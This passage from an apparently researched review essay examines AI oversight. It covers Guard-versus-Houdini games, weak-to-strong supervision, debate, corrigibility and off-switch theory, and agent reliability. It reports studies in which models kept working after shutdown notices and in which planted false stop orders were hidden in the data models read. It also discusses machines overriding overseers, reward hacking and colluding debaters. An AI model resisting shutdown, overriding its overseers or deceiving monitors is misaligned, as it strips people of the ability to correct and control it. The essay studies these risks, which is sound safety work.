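The third column is more encouraging. In three games, raising both sides' ability by the same amount favours the Guard. Backdoor Code is the exception, but the stronger Houdinis there were just more likely to produce working faults, and were no better at hiding them.

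Those differences matter for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the final machine is 1,000 points above the first Guard in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to the game rating in either role, and the Guard has an 800-point advantage in the game when the two are equally able. If the first Guard oversees the final machine directly, the Houdini's game rating is 200 points higher than the Guard's, and the Guard wins 24% of the time. With six equal steps, each Houdini is only 167 points ahead in general ability, so its game rating is 633 points lower than its Guard's. The Guard wins each step with a probability of about 97.5%, and all six with a probability of about 86%.

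If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps only add opportunities to fail. The success rates in the table are already based on the best number of steps for each game. Multiplying the probabilities is also valid only if the steps are independent and a machine that loses to its Guard can then be trusted to guard the next machine, and a game provides limited evidence for these assumptions.

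Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, so the results don't show whether a machine would choose to deceive or how well it would do so with practice. The Wargames resembled fiction more than a real escape. In 12% of the transcripts, the scientist whom the AI tried to manipulate was Dr Anya Sharma, a stock character from a chatbot website. Newer models have long since overtaken those in the study. The finding most likely to last is that the odds of successful oversight depend heavily on the task, so overseers can improve them by choosing tasks that favour the Guard.

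### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, to see what it would learn. The weak model stood in for people and the strong one for a future superhuman machine. On some tasks the strong model became better than the weak one, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. But *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that the results also suggested existing alignment methods may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

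A student can surpass its teacher because it has already learned much from its earlier training. If the teacher mislabels a few sentences at random, the correct pattern is the easiest one for the student to learn, but if the teacher always makes the same mistake, the student may learn the mistake too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theoretical work that supports this explanation. In that work, the student surpasses the teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's errors, and its gain grows with the misfit between the two models.

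Later methods try to limit the damage from bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains the strong model to predict whether it can already answer a question correctly, so that it can ignore weak labels likely to do harm. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) gives a student several weak teachers and adjusts the weight each one gets. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. In 2026, researchers were still working out the conditions under which weak supervision succeeds. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of earlier training, and *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) examines how to choose weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

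A superintelligence's teacher may be unable to tell success from failure, because the student sometimes disagrees with her in both cases. In an experiment, researchers can tell them apart by comparing the teacher's and the student's answers with the correct ones. But a method that teaches a machine to overrule people when it knows better is safe only if the machine overrules them for that reason.

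### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a weaker judge decides between them. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), if both systems argue optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can answer any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows only moderately with the size of the question. PSPACE contains all the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and many of them appear far beyond what such a judge could solve alone.

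Roughly, debate works because the judge doesn't have to check the whole argument. If an argument has a million steps, the opponent can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after twenty rounds the judge has only one step to check. But the honest debater must be able to find the error. Some flawed arguments may be so complex that neither side can locate the flaw, and researchers are still working on protocols that reduce this risk.

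Experiments with people give moderate evidence that debate helps a weaker judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 participants, on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, and participants chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

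Debate therefore corrected people who had started out wrong, which is what an overseer needs. But 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people reached 65.3%.

AI judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall may be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues let panels of similar AI judges deliberate, outnumbered judges that were right switched to the majority's view more often than outnumbered judges that were wrong, so adding more copies of the same judge is not an easy solution.

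*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may help explain the mixed results. The researchers gave programming and logic problems to five pairs of stronger and weaker models. The stronger model proposed an answer, a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but had no benefit in the other two.

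The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. If it is right, an overseer doesn't need to match the machine, but she does need a capable critic that doesn't cooperate with the machine, and she must be able to check the critic's objections. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

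Developers can also train models through debate, by rewarding the debater that persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 with mixed results. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that this training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. In the other study, training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

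### What a machine knows and what it can do

Overseers might not need to outthink a machine every time if they control what it knows and what it can do. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that these two factors limit a machine's effect on the world more than its intelligence does. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have worked out the theory of relativity because he lacked the necessary mathematics and measurements. Rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they controlled armies and budgets.

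Luuk models research as a search through possible ideas, of which a fraction r would work. An agent of intelligence b goes straight to the best idea with probability b and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of choosing a working idea is b + (1 − b)r, so an agent of intelligence b₁ finds working ideas faster than one of intelligence b₂ by a factor of

[b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r]

For b₁ = 0.9 and b₂ = 0.1, the factor is 1.7 if half the ideas would work and 8.3 if one in a hundred would. It can't exceed b₁/b₂, which is 9 here. Intelligence also doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time when each test was a slow physical experiment, compared with 9.4 when tests were digital and a hundred times faster.

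The limit of 9 is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk chose, so it is less informative than it looks. A weaker comparison agent raises the limit to 1,000, and nothing in the model shows which value describes people. Luuk also acknowledges that the model omits knowledge gained by reasoning alone. The point about slow experiments is more robust because it holds however large the ratio is.

When Luuk added compulsory approval delays to the digital simulation, the more intelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The less intelligent agent was already wasting most of its time on bad ideas, so the delays slowed it proportionately less. A fast machine that must wait for approval from a slow person, such as the slow chief executive, loses much of the benefit of its speed unless it can bypass the approval.

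Luuk therefore recommends limiting machines' permissions, keeping dangerous knowledge in separate compartments, and requiring several people or a physical key to authorise critical actions. These measures protect least in purely digital settings, where a machine can test ideas and act on them before anyone responds. Luuk accepts that they would ultimately be futile if every complex system had a flaw that gave access to its critical functions and a superintelligence were sure to find it. But Luuk argues that superintelligence alone would not make them futile, because that would depend on how people had built the particular system.

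Luuk also accepts part of Aguirre's argument about competition, since companies have commercial reasons to give machines broad permissions and remove approvals that slow them down. Where approvals remain, the people giving them have to understand what they are authorising, but may have only the machine's explanation to rely on.

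## Whether a machine can be built to accept shutdown and correction

Permissions, approvals and stop buttons restrain a machine only as long as it leaves them in place. If a superintelligence could get round any barrier, people would have to rely on its willingness to stop. Instrumental convergence suggests that open-ended goals would make it unwilling. Researchers have proposed several designs for a machine that would accept shutdown, and have measured how often language models stop when told to.

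### What corrigibility requires

Nate Soares and three colleagues gave corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, its standard definition in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists its four conditions. A corrigible machine:

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break;
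- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

A machine is not corrigible if it stops whenever someone presses its shutdown button but talks its operators out of pressing it, or if it accepts shutdown but builds a successor that doesn't. The second failure would be a serious problem in an intelligence explosion.

It is easy to make a machine accept shutdown and correction if it does nothing useful. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) therefore asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

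Soares and colleagues looked for a way to adjust a machine's goal so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the best Soares's group could achieve was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A simple compensation scheme shows the difficulty. Suppose a machine expects 100 points if it finishes its work and none if someone stops it first. If its designers award it 99 points for a shutdown, it still has a reason to resist, and if they award 101, it has a reason to provoke one. Exactly 100 gives it no reason to do either, but also no reason to repair a broken switch.

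### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a machine that tries to give a person what she wants but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to her by proposing the action and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine thinks that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If she never errs, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best option. The result changes if the machine is 95% sure that the action is good:

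| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 0 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |

In the last row, the machine overrides her to serve her, because it expects her to block good actions more often than bad ones.

In general, let p be the machine's confidence, e the person's error rate, G the gain from a good action and L the loss from a bad one. Deferring beats acting when

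(1 − p)(1 − e)L > peG

The left side is the expected harm her correct vetoes prevent, and the right side is the expected benefit her mistaken vetoes block. With the values of G and L above and a 20% error rate, the machine stops deferring once it is more than about 89% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the other options, however confident the machine is. Deferring is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the person's decision, unlike a lightning strike that turned the machine off, is evidence about whether the action is a mistake. If the person can err, the machine keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about what she wants, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds.

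A machine is sometimes right to override people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The worry is that a superintelligence might see adults the same way. The more it knows, the surer it is likely to be, and the more mistakes it will expect its overseers to make by comparison, so the game's incentive to defer is likely to fade as ability grows. Higher stakes strengthen that incentive. If the bad outcome were −200 instead of −20, a machine that was 95% sure would average −0.5 by acting and 5.6 by deferring, even to someone who errs a fifth of the time.

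### Misleading answers and private knowledge

A person's answer may also fail to express what she wants. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant called Rob that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is certain to reflect her preference. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, Rob does better by not asking. Alice might mislead Rob by lying or deceiving herself, or Rob might mishear her.

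The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. Neth replies that if people's answers can mislead the machine, the approach depends entirely on the machine's initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. A machine with strange initial beliefs could treat every objection as a mistake.

Neth also doubts that the machine would always choose to get the information. The case for deferring resembles I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine could not be certain of this. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case might also avoid information because it could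 be misleading.

The hotel example is less alarming than the 1.2% figure makes it seem. If Alice misleads Rob 2% of the time, Rob gains only about 0.3 points by not asking her, so a small built-in preference for asking would make him defer again. But Neth is more concerned about irreversible actions, such as a cure for climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. In such cases, a machine confident enough to act without asking could do damage that no later correction would repair.

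Even a person who never errs may lack facts that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

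| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and allow on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. The pair does better, averaging (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The assistant then bypasses the user on legacy code, even though both want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

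If the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she could allow the two good combinations and block the two bad ones, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Deferring would then be best again. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a machine can always leave the decision to the person if it can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the person more information, or allowing a limited amount of communication, can make the machine defer less. This is discouraging for superintelligence, because a machine that knows far more than its overseer could probably communicate only a fraction of what it knows.

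Other variants add more machines or more rounds. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, model two machines and a fallible person, and find cases where a machine becomes more willing to accept supervision as the person becomes less rational. In *The Oversight Game*, a machine learns over many rounds when to ask, and a person learns when to intervene. If the designers set the costs and penalties so that the two sides' incentives align, and if asking is a burden to the machine, any extra autonomy that benefits the machine cannot harm the person. In one simulation, the overseer knew nothing about the task and only picked random moves that avoided lava, yet the pair learned to finish it without any safety violations. But the person can intervene only when the machine chooses to ask, so the guarantee depends on getting the incentives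 right beforehand.

### Theorems that predict resistance

Thornley considers a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The main theorem assumes, among other things, that the machine has consistent preferences, plans ahead, and cares only about what results, not whether it interfered with the button. Such a machine will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

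Suppose a machine expects 100 points if nobody presses its shutdown button and 60 if somebody does. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50% and it expects 80 points. If interfering cuts the chance to 10%, it expects 96, so it gains by interfering if doing so uses up fewer than 16 points. Thornley proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button. This is a problem because long projects need patient agents.

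Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. A dog that has picked up something foul would prefer to eat it, but may still drop it when his owner tells him to. A request could also change a machine's choice, both because it is evidence that carrying on might be disastrous and because a machine that cares about people's wishes will care whether it defies them.

In the off-switch game, being told to stop may not give a machine enough evidence to make it stop. Suppose a machine is 95% sure its action is good, and a person who is wrong a fifth of the time tells it to stop. Its confidence should fall to about 83%, but the expected value of carrying on is still +4.8. If the bad outcome is −200, the expected value is about −26.5 and the machine stops. This supports Thorstad's claim that a machine would have most reason to listen when its action could be catastrophic. However,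 the machine has to recognise that danger, and it may have misjudged it. Thorstad suggests letting people express how serious their concern is, which would help if the machine believed them.

A machine that cares about people's wishes would have a further reason to obey. A forum version of *The shutdown problem* answers in part that nobody can yet reliably make, or recognise, a machine that always does what people want. Thorstad replies that a machine can fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He compares it to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, which has little bearing on machines that give real weight to orders. But people bred dogs for obedience over thousands of years, and an off switch is needed most for a machine that may not care about orders.

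The same disagreement affects the argument from instrumental convergence. Thorstad points out that a machine may have many goals, and that a catastrophe would frustrate a lot of them. Survival may help with one goal without being the best choice overall. Predicting resistance in a catastrophe therefore requires assumptions about what the machine's goals are and how much weight each has.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to derive such goals from training. They start from the premise that many goals fit the same training record. For example, agents in the video game CoinRun earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, an agent ignored it and ran to the end, because "reach the coin" and "reach the end" had fitted the training equally well.

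Now suppose the machine is in a new situation where it can shut down or go on to states it never met in training. Among these are n states to which it can keep returning. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any goal that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice.
2. Swap the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to one of the n states. The new goal fits the training equally well, because training included neither state.
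3. The new goal favours staying on, since the machine can collect the higher value again and again, whereas it can shut down only once.
4. There are n possible swaps, each with a different result, so for every goal that favours shutdown there are at least n that don't.

At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore avoid shutdown, where n is the number of such states. With four states the share is 80%, and with 99 it is 99%. Treating this share as a probability assumes that training is equally likely to produce every goal that fits. The proof also assumes that the machine is patient and that its values are never negative. If the machine gave a negative value to continuing after a stop order, returning to that state repeatedly would only make things worse.

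Thorstad disputes the assumption of equal likelihood with the example of an unattended albino snake. A person who has never encountered one, but has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, will probably not steal it, whereas the theorem would treat every possible response as equally likely. Language models also generalize from familiar cases to new ones, so a model with experience of many shutdown requests would probably respond to a new one similarly.

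This objection is right about the percentages, which repeat the mistake in the lottery argument that most possible goals would be bad for people. But it doesn't rule out agents learning the wrong general lesson, as they did in CoinRun. Krakovna and Kramar list equal likelihood as a simplifying assumption and would like later work to relax it. Until someone does, their theorem shows that an agent that behaves well in training may still resist shutdown elsewhere, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

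### A machine with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's theorem applies to a machine that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training machines to have no such preference. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory's length is how long the machine runs before shutdown. The machine would prefer earning five coins in one hour to three in one hour, but would have no preference between three coins in one hour and five in two hours.

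Having no preference between two options is different from finding them equally good. If a machine found three coins in one hour exactly as good as five in two hours, and also as good as six in two hours, it would have to find five and six equally good, and it would have no reason to work well. Thornley's machine doesn't rank a shorter run against a longer one.

Suppose the machine could spend one coin to make shutdown less likely. However long it ran, it would have one coin fewer than if it had saved the money. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* explains that, under certain further conditions, such a machine never pays to change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown.

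In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) aim to make agents accept shutdown by training them with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. The agent learns to vary the length at random and to work well within whichever length it gets. Agents trained this way to collect coins in small simulated grids scored close to the maximum on both.

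Thorstad argues that the remedy imposes a "safety tax" by making machines much less useful. The remedy's measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best result for the same length of life. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short life or 100 in a long one. If it picks each length half the time, it averages 50.5 coins but gets a perfect score, because it collects as many as it can in each life. An ordinary agent would choose the long life and collect 100. The agent loses at most half of the available coins when there are two lengths, but it could lose almost nine-tenths when there are ten and only one allows much work.

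Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The man ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. The best reply is that the machine is deliberately designed to ignore how its actions affect its chance of shutdown, so that it has no reason to influence that chance. People can often keep the machine running themselves. The loss of usefulness might be negligible for a machine that answers questions in a data centre. It would be larger for a space probe that has to protect its own power supply for years, unless the designers counted only shutdown by people as the end of a trajectory.

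### Putting deference above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a machine with five values, ranked in this order: defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid effects that close off future options, and do its ordinary task. Each value has a separate score, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the lower values could make up for a failure to defer.

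Suppose the task score can range from −10 to 10. In the simplest case, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting for approval scores +1 for deference and acting without it scores −1, so a machine that doesn't wait loses 2 × 43 = 86 points. It could gain at most 85 points from truthfulness, caution and the task together. This works only because the task score has a limit. Without one, some task score would always be large enough to outweigh deference.

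Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make a machine corrigible across a certain class of environments. The result is less surprising given that, in this class, the reward is positive for some catastrophes and the machine can tamper with its reward to raise it further. A more useful theorem covers machines that have learned the five scores imperfectly. It shows that their chance of breaking a safety condition is at most a constant times the size of their errors. This offers little protection if the errors are large in situations unlike the training data, where a superintelligence would probably do its most valuable work. Nayebi accepts that the problem then becomes the quality and coverage of that data. If an attacker can alter the machine, no general procedure can decide whether it will stay corrigible, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

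This design can also make the machine less useful, because it waits for permission whenever it can. In the file-deletion example, a machine that couldn't communicate would be worth 1 on average instead of 7/4. Nayebi's machines can send messages, however, and one that truthfully reported the type of code would raise the value to 2. The only drawback would then be the user's time, but that is the main drawback when a machine works at superhuman speed, as with the slow chief executive.

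Another proposal is to make being shut down the machine's primary goal. Conitzer considers this in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, and Goldstein and the philosopher Pamela Robinson defend a similar design in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). If such a machine escaped its makers' control, it would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had objected that it might manipulate people into shutting it down, for example by threatening harm. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks. Such a machine would still fail Thornley's requirement that a machine not try to get its shutdown button pressed.

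### What models do when told to stop

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) carried out what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment of resistance to shutdown. They asked thirteen leading models to solve mathematics problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts.

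In those attempts, the researchers had not told the models that shutdown mattered more than solving the problems. When they added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the researchers explained that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

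Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. According to Thorstad, three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the pair added an explanation of how to comply to the strictest instructions. The models also did not resist when told that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more, so these results are evidence against such a drive in the models tested.

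If a model avoids shutdown to finish its assigned problems but accepts it when clearly instructed to, that is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence. The model still has a reason to stay in operation, as the thesis predicts, because doing so helps it finish the task, but it gives more weight to an explicit order. That is reassuring as long as people foresee the conflict and state the priority, which is much easier for a list of mathematics problems than for a project that lasts years.

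Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophes from the study. No model's task could have caused serious harm, most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4, and one task is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. In October 2026, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, published much broader evidence in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted an order to stop at ten points in records of programming work, using 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections and six versions of the order, for a total of 63,000 tests across seven models. A model could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from its authorised operator.

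Most models nearly always stopped. Overall non-compliance was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. Removing the signature check made a large difference. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop orders in data that the models read during their work, where the right response was to carry on. The results for Terminal-Bench 2 were:

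| Model | Ignored a real order, signature check available | Ignored a real order, no check available | Obeyed a false order, no check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
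| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

If orders carry no signature to prove who sent them, an outsider can easily stop a model that obeys every order, while a model that distrusts orders may ignore its own operator. Fable 5 was among the most suspicious models when it could not check who sent an order, and the most compliant when it could. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is giving the order.

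Doubt about whether the order was genuine doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In the developers' conversations, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. Models often gave the unfinished task as their reason. When an order to stop mentioned that the budget was nearly exhausted, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the same conversations, models ignored 2.7% of plain requests to stop but only 0.3% of notices that the team had cancelled the task. This difference fits the idea that models resist mainly because they are trying to finish the task, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing.

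Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each complied in all 3,000 tests in the developers' conversations. If the tests were independent, a true failure rate above 0.1% would be unlikely. But the tests came from only 50 sessions, so the uncertainty is greater. Even a 0.1% failure rate would be far too high for a machine that takes a million actions in an afternoon. The models also had little at stake beyond a piece of software. A superintelligence with its own goal might have much more to lose from stopping, and might behave well in a test for that reason.

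## Whether reliability rises with capability

A superintelligence could stop whenever anyone told it to and still do its work unreliably. This problem may fade as machines improve, since a machine that never made mistakes would be perfectly reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfectly accurate machines but think it has almost no practical value for others, and no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks. Two equally accurate agents can also differ in reliability, because one may always fail on the same tasks while the other fails on different tasks each time.

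### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database.

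Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, injected faults into about a fifth of the tool calls, changed data formats, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was. Another model searched the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount. All twelve measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
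|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task | Little improvement |
| Same kinds of action | 1 minus the average difference between attempts in their mix of actions | Fairly high |
| Same order of actions | 1 minus the share of edits needed to turn one attempt's sequence into another's | Lower than for kinds of action |
| Steady use of resources | e^(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean for cost, time and calls | Uneven, especially on GAIA |
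| Robustness to faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy | Near the maximum |
| Robustness to new formats | Accuracy with new formats ÷ normal accuracy | Near the maximum |
| Robustness to rewording | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy | Varies widely, modest gains |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate, within bands of confidence | Clear improvement |
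| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Brier measure | 1 minus the Brier score | Better on τ-bench |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a breach | Clear improvement |
| Mildness of breaches | 1 minus the average severity on tasks with a breach | Mostly minor or moderate breaches |

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier measure, excluding the last two rows. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues call the gains over 24 months small. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

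Whether the improvement is small depends partly on the scale, because the shortfall from a perfect score fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13. Across all 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability were strongly correlated (about 0.92), but ten extra percentage points of accuracy went with a rise of less than 0.03 in reliability.

But some of that reliability is just accuracy. More than three-quarters of the difference between the lowest and highest overall scores comes from the Brier measure, on which an overconfident agent can score better just by being right more often. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would score 0.17 if it succeeded on 17% of tasks and 0.80 if it succeeded on 80%, even though it never recognised a failure. The most accurate agent in the study scored 0.81, less than the 0.84 it would have scored by reporting 80% confidence on every task. Its discrimination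 was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The evidence that agents are inconsistent is weaker than it first appeared. A mistake in the preliminary version gave a score of zero to every task on which the five attempts didn't all have the same outcome. After the correction, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five attempts per task, an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task would score about 0.49 on average. The most accurate agent scored 0.85, so it must have failed mostly on the same tasks each time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of doing a task.

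The study has other limits. Two tests cover little of what agents do, and the airline test used only 26 of its original 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each test used only one arrangement of tools and instructions around the model. The researchers turned off the randomness in a model's choice of words where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than in normal use. They also had to block several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies on the web.

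### How errors accumulate within a task

The Princeton measures treat each task as a unit, but long tasks give a system more chances to go wrong. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this. Suppose a task is a series of steps, any of which could ruin the attempt, and the risk per unit of work never changes. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

probability of success = 2^(−t/h)

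Here t is the time the task takes a skilled human, and h is the half-life, which is the same as the time horizon at 50% success. Solving for t gives the horizon at a higher success rate. At 99% success, t is only 1.45% of h.

Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported in November that the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, meaning that they could complete more than three days' work half the time. With a constant failure rate, a system with that horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes, and 99.9% only on tasks of about 2 minutes. Users who could tolerate only one failure in a thousand would therefore need to check its work every couple of minutes.

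Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, gave up the constant rate after seeing an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which in terms of the half-life is

probability of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the original model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, usually close to 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a given half-life, a lower k means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones. The consequences for a 27-hour horizon are severe:

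| Required success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations and are unreliable. Ord reports that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. He concludes that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", although much useful work requires 99% reliability.

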